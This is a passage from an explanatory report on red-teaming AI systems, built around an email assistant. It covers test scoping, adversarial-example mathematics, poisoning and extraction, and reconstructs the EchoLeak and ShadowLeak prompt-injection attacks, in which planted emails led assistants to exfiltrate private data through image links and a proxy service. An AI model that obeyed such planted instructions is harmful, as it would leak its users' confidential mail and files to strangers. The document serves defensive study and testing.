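The testers and the owner also write down what counts as a pass before testing starts. If they wait until the results are in, a company with a launch date will be tempted to dismiss three leaked contracts in 300 attempts as only 1%. The type of criterion depends on the scenario. For the stolen key, it might be that a tester who holds the key can open only one mailbox and that security staff notice within an hour, since a rate makes little sense there. For rude text, the owner may accept some failures.

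For the planted instruction, the company might require that no contract reaches an outside address in 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an assistant that really leaked once in every 100 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300). A pass therefore suggests that the true rate is below 1%, but only for emails like the ones the testers sent. A stranger who thinks of better wording or sends several thousand emails could still succeed.

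### The OWASP manual's eight phases

An exercise begins with scoping. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, covers the whole exercise in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the draft went out for comment. The table is based on that description.

| Phase | What the team does | What it produces |
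|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets objectives, assembles the skills needed | An agreed scope and rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target's design, behaviour and defences | A profile of the target, for example which family of models it uses, judging by how it refuses requests |
| Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and compares the chart with known threats | A concrete test plan |
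| Exploitation | Carries out the attacks, grouped by type of harm | Confirmed exploits |
| Persistence | Checks whether an attack outlasts one chat session, for instance in an agent's memory, and whether it reaches forbidden actions | A finding on how long and how far an attacker could keep control |
| Impact assessment | Works out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread | A severity rating for each finding |
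| Reporting | Scores the results so that others can reproduce them | Reports for executives, engineers and compliance staff |
| Remediation | Turns each successful attack into a defence | Detection rules, and tests that engineers rerun after every change |

For the email assistant, persistence could mean that the stranger uses a planted email to make the assistant save a false note in its memory, such as a standing request to copy an outside address on every contract. The stranger would then need to succeed only once. None of the team's four scenarios covers memory, and the team may not know that the assistant has a memory until they map the system.

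The team splits the 22 days in the first phase, when it knows least, and writes the detailed test plan in the third, after reconnaissance. It is therefore better to revise the split after mapping. For example, if the testers discover that the mail server already blocks emails with attachments to outside addresses, ten days is too long to spend on the leak.

In the impact assessment, the team then rates each risk again, based on what happened. Comparing the two ratings shows where the team's first guesses were wrong, which helps it scope the next exercise.

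The manual is new, and neither OWASP's summary nor NeuralTrust's account includes evidence that teams following it find more flaws than teams that don't. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in the manual, since the company sells AI security and the draft's appendix features one of its jailbreak techniques.

### Problems with the arithmetic

The 22-day split is less exact than it looks. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they rank scenarios without showing how far apart they are. Multiplying the scores treats an impact of 5 as exactly 25% worse than an impact of 4, which nobody on the team claimed.

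Suppose the team's judgements stay the same and only the values behind the labels change. The five levels of impact now stand for losses of $1,000, $3,000, $10,000, $30,000 and $100,000, and the five levels of likelihood stand for yearly chances of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The 22 days would then divide as follows.

| Scenario | Scores of 1 to 5 | Impact as losses | Impact as losses, likelihood as chances |
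|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through a planted instruction | 10 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Stolen service key | 7.5 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Rude text | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Recovered training data | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, the time for rude text falls from two and a half days to about an hour, and rude text drops below the training data in the ranking. The leak, the stolen key and the training data stay in that order whatever values the team assigns to the levels, because the leak scores at least as high as the key on both scales and the key scores higher than the training data on both. Rude text has the highest likelihood and the lowest impact, so it could rank anywhere from first to last depending on the values chosen.

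A team can reasonably use scores to start a discussion about what to test, without following them to the half-day. But that doesn't justify dividing time in proportion to the scores. Estimating rough losses and probabilities is more honest, because colleagues can dispute a figure of $100,000 in a way they can't dispute a score of 5.

Proportional shares also have a problem that better numbers would not fix, which is that a large risk can take little time to test. The owner could give a tester a copy of the service key, and within a day the tester would know what it opens. Testing the planted instruction could take any number of days, since there is always another wording to try. It would make more sense to use the scores to decide which scenarios to test first, and then ask how many days each one needs to produce an answer that would change what the owner does.

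### Guessing at likelihoods

The 4 for the planted instruction is a judgement, and the 2026 Top 10 shows how hard it is to replace judgement with data. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. This time the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to be classified. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said it was the first time in three years that the data had been good enough to influence the decision. Cyber Security News reports that the vote still counted for about 75%, so practitioners largely determined the order.

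Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the list at all if OWASP ranked risks by raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean cases reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk".

This may well be right, but the same argument could justify ranking any risk higher than its incident record suggests. Some voters also have a stake in the result. OWASP's (2026) launch announcement quotes one contributor, Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. However, incident counts are a poor guide to likelihood even when complete. They don't show how many systems were exposed, and they overrepresent failures that people notice. A company may never learn, for example, that its assistant forwarded a contract.

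For the email assistant, a team that trusted the vote would score the planted instruction 4, while one that trusted the incident count might score it 2. With a 2, the leak would get six and a half days and the stolen key nearly ten, so this one disputed score changes which scenario comes first. The evidence on outcomes is stronger, because OWASP found that votes and incidents agree closely on sensitive information disclosure. The team can therefore be fairly confident that assistants leak data, but less confident about how often an attacker's planted text is the cause.

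More data may come eventually. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. Until companies share more, a team can at least work out its split with the highest and lowest likelihoods it finds believable and see whether the order changes.

### Failures that nobody listed

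A proportional split gives no time to a scenario that nobody wrote down. The four scenarios here do not include an email that makes the assistant report the wrong account number when it summarises an invoice. A clerk who pays invoices would probably have thought of that first. If the team scored this scenario 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, it would take almost five days, and every other scenario would lose about a fifth of its time.

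Catalogues help only with what someone has already seen. The defenders in the drone wargame missed about half of the red team's attacks, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect surprises. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says the new proof supports a security model in which owners continuously monitor and update their AI systems. On that view, a company should expect to scope its tests again after the assistant gains a new tool or a new model, even if its first attempt was thorough.

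Teams usually address this within a single exercise by reserving time for open exploration, when testers can follow up odd behaviour that fits no scenario. If the team reserves four of its 22 days, it can still spend about eight on the planted instruction and about six on the stolen key. There is no formula for how much time to reserve. Testers may also drift towards whatever is easiest to break, as crowdworkers did in earlier exercises, so it helps if they record what they tried as well as what they found.

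The other common approach is to bring in people who know the work the system does. Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide for a company that makes AI testing tools, cites NIST's guidance on domain expertise in red teams. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also provides for an expert on the AI system itself. The two kinds of expert notice different omissions. For example, a payments clerk knows which payments go out without a second check, while an engineer knows that the assistant keeps a memory between sessions. Consulting them saves the most work while the team is still writing scenarios, when an hour of the clerk's time could redirect several days of testing.

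## How are adversarial examples generated?

A stranger who wants the email assistant to forward a contract has to get a message through the company's spam filter and then get the assistant to follow its instructions. The spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" and "legitimate". Most of the theory of adversarial examples comes from classifiers, especially those that label photographs, because their mistakes are easy to count. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to calculate them for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI.

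### The textbook problem

The tester starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, then looks for the change, within a fixed limit, that makes the model's error as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The original input as a list of numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph |
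| y | The correct label |
| θ | The model's weights, which the tester cannot change |
| δ | The change the tester adds, with one number for each number in x |
| S | The set of changes the tester may make |
| L | The loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from y |

The set S usually limits the change in any single number to at most ε. This is called an ℓ∞ bound because the ℓ∞ norm of a list of changes is the size of the largest one. Digital photographs commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the tester raise or lower each value by at most eight steps, which a viewer would hardly notice.

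The bound is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, a tester could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error.

A tester can also look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give both versions of the problem in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and point out that only some mistakes matter to an attacker. A malware author wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and gains little if it flags a harmless program as malicious. For most neural networks, nobody can compute the exact maximum in a reasonable time, so practical methods all approximate it.

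### One step along the gradient

The cheapest approximation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, showing how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Developers already compute similar slopes for the weights when they train a network, and the same procedure gives the slopes for the input. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

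x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. Every number in the input therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, whether its slope is steep or almost flat.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. For a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, altering pixel values by about the smallest step the image format can record changed a network's label.

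### A spam filter with three inputs

A small example shows why the method works. Suppose the spam filter rates each email from 0 to 1 on three features, namely how many links it contains, how closely it resembles the staff's ordinary mail, and how urgent it sounds. The filter multiplies these by the weights 1, −2 and 3, adds the results, and blocks the email if the total is above zero. There is no offset, meaning no constant added to the total. The stranger's email rates (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so its score is

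(1 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the filter blocks it.

In a linear classifier like this one, the slope of the score for each feature is simply that feature's weight. To lower the score, the stranger moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With ε at 0.1, he uses fewer links, writes more like a colleague and sounds less urgent. The email now rates (0.3, 0.2, 0.0), and its score is

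(1 × 0.3) − (2 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.0) = −0.1

so the filter lets it through. The score fell by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6. No other change within the bound could have lowered it further, which is why the one-step method is exact for linear classifiers. The same arithmetic gives the smallest bound that would have worked, 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083.

Random changes do much worse. If the stranger moved each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, only this combination, out of eight possible ones, would get the email through.

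With three features, he had to change the email noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n features, an average weight of size m and a change of at most ε to each feature, the best change moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of features, even if ε stays the same. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and each number moves by 4/255, the score shifts by about 23.6. If the weights are all about that size, random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06.

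Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones. They argue that neural networks share this weakness because designers choose nearly linear components to make the networks easier to train. Vassilev and colleagues cite another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label but people don't perceive. The two explanations are compatible, since a nearly linear model could add up thousands of such patterns.

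### Repeating the step

A neural network is only roughly linear, so the slopes at the original input can be misleading a short distance away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Πₓ₊ₛ(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a colour value started at 0.50, the bound is 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, projection sets it to 0.53. Testers often run the procedure from several random points inside the permitted range, in case one fails to produce an adversarial example.

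To check how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starts for each of several test images. It ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other attacks relying only on gradients would probably not do much better.

That is encouraging for testers, but it doesn't prove they have found the worst case. All of the starts could miss an isolated input that is more damaging. Some defences also make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, so a tester has to design an attack specifically for that defence.

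Some variations make the method more practical for attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, in which a single δ causes errors on most images, so the attacker does not need to calculate a new one for each image. They also describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else. A printed object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so researchers optimise the change over many simulated views of the object.

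### Attacking without the weights

The formulas above need the gradient, which an outsider usually can't calculate. Black-box testers can estimate it from queries or use another model's gradient instead.

Suppose the stranger can see the spam filter's scores but not its weights. He adds 0.01 to the first feature and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.51, so the first weight is 1. He finds the other weights with two more queries. Testing each number in the photograph this way would take over 150,000 queries, so practical methods estimate the slopes with fewer queries or search in some other way. If the service returns only a label, a tester can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels.

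Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, however, reports that attacks on commercial image classifiers in the cloud work less well than research papers suggest, and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in those papers. Many systems also give outsiders no useful feedback. A spam filter, for example, normally shows a sender no score, and the sender may never learn whether the email arrived.

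In a transfer attack, the tester can generate adversarial examples without querying the target. She trains or downloads a substitute model, generates the examples with full access to it, and then tries them on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection system using a substitute they had trained.

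Substitute models are easy to find. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a large study of how adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, uses 98 undefended models, including 17 from a single public code repository.

Transferred examples are usually weaker than those made for the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 46% when the attacker had its weights and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. A company that tests its filter only with transferred examples is likely to overestimate how well the filter would resist an attacker who had stolen a copy of it.

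### Why text is harder

A colour value in an image can be changed slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51 for example, but the word "invoice" can't be changed gradually into "receipt". A language model converts words into lists of numbers, so a tester with access to its weights can calculate a gradient. However, the gradient usually points to numbers that don't correspond to any word, so the tester has to test real substitutions. If each word in a 20-word email can be kept or replaced with one of five acceptable synonyms, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible versions.

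The change must also preserve the meaning, which is hard to express as a limit on the size of the change. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" removes only one word but reverses the instruction. A careful paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. Similarly, attackers who alter malware to evade a detector must make sure it still runs.

The goal of an attack is harder to define for chatbots and assistants. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about adversarial machine learning for language models, that an attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but "harmful" output has no formal definition. The usual limit on changes to the input also doesn't apply, because dangerous instructions are unacceptable however the user asked for them. A jailbreak can therefore use any text of any length.

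Researchers have automated the search for prompts that get past a model's training. Their programs generate many variations of a prompt, measure how close each one comes to a chosen outcome, and repeat the process with the best ones. The programs can't measure harm directly, so they optimise a measurable proxy for it. Rando and colleagues say this kind of search is extremely inefficient, sometimes little better than random guessing, and prone to producing gibberish. Citing work from 2024, they say that people are still better than programs at finding worst-case prompts.

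This makes a negative result harder to interpret. When projected gradient descent fails against an image classifier, the tester has at least tried a strong method on a clearly defined problem. But an automated search that finds no prompt to make the email assistant leak a contract may just have been a poor search. Testing the planted-instruction scenario therefore requires skilled people as well as software, even though people are slower and their results are harder to compare between exercises.

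### Attacks on training data and secrets

Adversarial machine learning also covers attacks that corrupt what a model learns or extract information from it.

Poisoning threatens integrity and availability. Early researchers sent spam containing many words common in legitimate mail. A filter that learned from these messages started blocking genuine email, and people stop using a filter that does this often enough. Other poisoning attacks teach a model to misbehave only on certain inputs. The attacker may not need to control much of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of malicious documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant, although the largest model was trained on more than 40 times as much data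 as the smallest.

Model extraction threatens confidentiality because the attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its weights or design. The three queries that revealed the spam filter's weights were a small example of this. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers cannot copy a realistic model exactly, so they aim for a copy that performs about as well. They often want the copy for another purpose, such as generating adversarial examples with full access to it before trying them on the original.

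Membership inference also threatens confidentiality, in this case that of the training data. If someone can show that a patient's record helped train a model of a rare disease, they have probably learned the patient's diagnosis. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so the simplest method calculates the loss on a record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. Developers can limit this attack with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee on how much anyone can learn about a single record. The guarantee covers the training data and does not prevent model extraction.

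### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Criminals may make little use of these mathematical methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers get what they want by simpler means. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

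The researchers then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues give a figure of 4,600 uncertain samples and report that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used optimisation.

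In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. This suggests that query counts, the usual measure of an attacker's effort in research, don't account for the time an attacker spends.

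Apruzzese and colleagues add that attackers face whole systems. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries, and an attacker who fools the neural network in the last layer still has to get past the others. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the main demand on an attacker's resources is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

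Other evidence supports them. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that one man had used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the service. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collects 32 security incidents involving AI and finds that many resulted from failures to follow established security practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection about network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it.

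The phishing study, though, examined pages about which the detector was unsure, and a well-optimised adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, as the handwritten digits did. Such a page would pass as legitimate, and the analysts would never see it. At the end of their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

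### What a worst-case test can promise

Defenders of gradient methods reply that a test can be useful without imitating the most likely attacker. Suppose the stranger can change each of the spam filter's three features by at most 0.05. The score can then fall by at most 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the filter will still block the email. This holds whether he calculates gradients, guesses or hires an expert on phishing.

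Carlini and colleagues argue that a neural network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow. They also compare worst-case testing with random testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a search directed at failures might find one quickly.

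Gradients also make the search faster without necessarily changing what it could find. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This strategy is much like the gradient-based one, and the main difference is that the attacker doesn't know in advance which changes are likely to help. A tester with the weights can therefore find in an afternoon adversarial examples that an attacker without them might eventually find by trial and error.

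A failed attack on a neural network does not prove that the network's answer will stay the same for every input change within a given bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. Some methods can prove this, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these methods reduce accuracy or require too much computation for large models.

The second limit is more serious for the company with the email assistant, because even a proven bound covers only the changes in S. A wig alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, and a cropped logo can fall far outside an 8/255 limit. Evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues suggests that real attackers mostly use changes outside S. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defend them as a minimum standard, since a model that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail under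 more realistic conditions too.

This is a fair defence of the research, but it does little to help the company choose among tests, because an ordinary model is likely to fail the minimum standard. With 22 tester-days, the company would do better to start with the tricks that phishing experts already know. Gradient-based tests make more sense for the filter's vendor, which has the weights and can use the results to train a better model. This balance could shift, since the phishing data dates from 2022 and Berlin's point about engineering costs would lose force if attack tools became cheap to build.

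### Training on the attacks

The vendor's main way to use those results is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues express it by putting a second problem around the first:

min over θ of E[max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before. The E stands for the average over the training data, and the outer part is the search for the weights that minimize this average worst-case loss. The developer takes a batch of examples, attacks the current model, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch, and repeats. The developer can't simply reuse old adversarial examples, because they were made for a model that has since changed. With a three-step attack, each batch takes about four gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary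 training.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on original digits and digits altered by the one-step attack, weighting the two equally. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the direction of the changes mattered far more than their presence. Mądry and colleagues then trained against the repeated attack and found that robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. Their best result on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks was 46% accuracy, and they wrote at the time that secure neural networks were "within reach".

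Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, shows how far image classifiers have come. He examined 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, where the most robust had these results:

| Images and bound | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

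An increase from 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10 is substantial, although the two figures come from different attacks. It took about seven years, and the best model still misclassifies a quarter of the images after changes that people would barely notice. The leaderboard's newest entry is from 2024. Rando and colleagues note that the field has since moved on to language models, and they call even this simplified problem "largely unsolved".

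Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared them with conventionally trained models of the same design and found that they scored between 4 and 14 points lower on average, depending on the images and the bound. He criticises papers for leaving out this comparison, because a buyer who reads that a robust model is 84% accurate can't tell whether the protection lowered accuracy by two points or ten. If the spam filter's accuracy fell by four points, a company that receives 10,000 emails a day would have 400 more of them in the wrong folder. That may be too many errors to accept in exchange for protection against an attack that its staff have never seen.

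Researchers had also hoped that adversarial training would make models see more as people do. Vassilev and colleagues report that it produces models with "more semantic meaning" than standard training. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four high-performing adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 other robust models, and concludes that a model can resist small changes to images without categorizing them as people do.

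## How does a flaw in a model become a breach of a system?

Even the best adversarially trained models make mistakes under attack, so a company with an email assistant should assume that someone can fool its model. The software around the model largely determines whether a stranger gains anything by fooling it.

### From a planted sentence to a leaked contract

In the planted-instruction scenario, the stranger's sentence reaches the model when the finance director asks for a summary of her unread mail, and the model wrongly treats the sentence as an instruction. The assistant can open the contract because the vendor gave it access to all her files, though it doesn't need that access to summarise unread mail. The model only produces text, so ordinary software then has to send the contract outside the company.

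*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists several methods researchers have demonstrated for getting stolen data to an attacker. The assistant's answer can include a picture whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text. The chat window requests the picture to display it, and the attacker reads the text in the request. A link works the same way, but only if the user clicks it. An assistant with tools can publish the data directly, for example in a public code repository. It might also leak information one bit at a time, if the attacker can see whether it used a particular tool.

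A specialist in adversarial machine learning who tests only the model would learn that it sometimes obeys planted text, but not whether this matters. A penetration tester who examines only the chat window would see that it loads images from outside servers, but might not report this because web pages do the same. Each finding looks minor until it is combined with the other, which is the best argument for a single test by people with both kinds of expertise.

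The attack's several steps also help defenders, because it fails if any one step fails. They don't have to fix the model if they can reliably stop data from leaving the system. Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Office programs and can read its user's mail and files. They named it EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public documents in *EchoLeak*. Some of their account is inference, because they did not reproduce the attack and Microsoft's filters are proprietary.

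The attacker can email an employee but cannot log in or query Copilot. He words his email as a normal business request, and a classifier that Microsoft used to catch planted instructions lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot about her work, Copilot searches her mail and files and adds relevant passages, including the attacker's email, to the model's input. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address in its answer. The instructions also tell the model not to mention the email, so the only sign the employee might see is what looks like a broken image.

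Two safeguards should still have kept that answer from reaching the attacker. The first was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A user would have had to click an ordinary link, so the researchers used a picture, which the chat window requests automatically. The second was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. It blocked requests to the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers sent the stolen text out through that service.

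| Step | What failed |
|---|---|
| The classifier passes the email | A model, which did not recognise the planted instruction |
| Copilot puts an outsider's email beside internal files | System design, which gave untrusted text access to private data |
| The model obeys the email | A model, which treated data as an instruction |
| The filter misses the link | Conventional security: incomplete filtering of output |
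| The chat window requests the picture | Conventional security: automatic loading of outside content |
| The Teams service passes the request on | Conventional security: server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address for him |

Only two of the six steps are model failures. A better model might have stopped the attack, but so might a more careful web developer with no training in machine learning.

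Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said in the advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although both records describe an attack that needs no login or user action.

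The public accounts do not establish which change broke the attack chain. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the vulnerability entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, attributes the leak to "Ai command injection" in a one-sentence description that mentions neither the link filter nor the Teams service. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications away from Copilot in some contexts. They also mention a change that strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Both are ordinary software changes that do not require the model to get better at distinguishing instructions from other text.

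Reddy and Gujral also predict which defences would work. They expect that a stricter content security policy or a list of permitted web addresses should stop the automatic leak, but that labelling outside text as untrusted should not be enough by itself. These predictions are based on reasoning, not tests, and are inconsistent in one place. Their table lists using only internal sources by default as failing to stop the automatic leak, but in the text they write that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text seems right, because an email can't affect the model's answer if the model never receives it.

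A similar case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained instructions to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a browser policy would not have helped, and the user's browser and her company's monitoring software might have shown no trace of it. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

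Copilot has had further leaks of this general type. Microsoft published another advisory on information disclosure in Copilot in May 2026, and a further one describes a command injection that could disclose information, which the company had already fully mitigated. This fits a recommendation by Sinha and colleagues to treat an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. Under that scheme, EchoLeak is a vulnerability that Microsoft could fix, while prompt injection is a class that remains open.

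### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

One famous attack doesn't show how often breaches happen this way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* covers more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products tested were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots.

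The study does not give the share of findings that were conventional security flaws. Its charts show how many operations each year tested for security problems and how many for harmful content, but not what they found. The red team also chose its five case studies to illustrate its lessons, so they are not a representative sample.

Only one of the five is a conventional flaw. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so an attacker could upload a malicious video file that made the service request internal resources for the attacker. This was server-side request forgery again, but it didn't involve a model error. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

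In the other four cases, the testers looked for harmful behaviour by models:

- They wrote forbidden requests on a picture, and a vision model that usually refused such requests as typed text often complied.
- They connected a jailbroken language model to speech software and built an automated scammer that could hold a conversation.
- They talked to a chatbot while playing a user in distress.
- They asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying their sex, and labelled 50 images for each prompt.

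The last two cases involve no attacker. None of the five combines a model's mistake with a software flaw, which is surprising in a study that recommends attacking whole systems. The study describes one such operation elsewhere, in a single sentence. The testers used prompts in less widely spoken languages to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted text that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A specialist in only security or only prompting might not have known both how to get the function names and how to use them.

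The study therefore supports testing for both kinds of flaw, but it can't show a company how to divide its time between them. Its most useful advice for designers is to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it.

Microsoft's red team has since spent a year testing agents that companies use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that planting text in outside content was still the most reliable way to break in. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, which means planting a false instruction in the agent's memory. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details such as the names of an agent's tools, which testers often got by asking the agent. Microsoft warns that testing a model by itself will not reveal several of these problems. The report shows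 what experienced testers try, but it doesn't measure how often their attacks work, because it describes frequency only in words such as "high".

### Limiting what an attacker can reach

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's probabilistic defences, helps the model tell outside text from the user's instructions, though the model can still confuse them. The software puts random markers around the outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes all of it, and tells the model not to obey anything inside.

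Least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs, can be deterministic. Microsoft advises developers to grant an agent permissions only when it needs them and to remove them after each use. When the finance director asks for a summary, the assistant's software could give it access only to unread mail. A planted sentence could still spoil the summary, but the model would have no contract to leak. The director would lose some convenience, since the assistant could no longer compare a new email with an old contract unless she gave it access.

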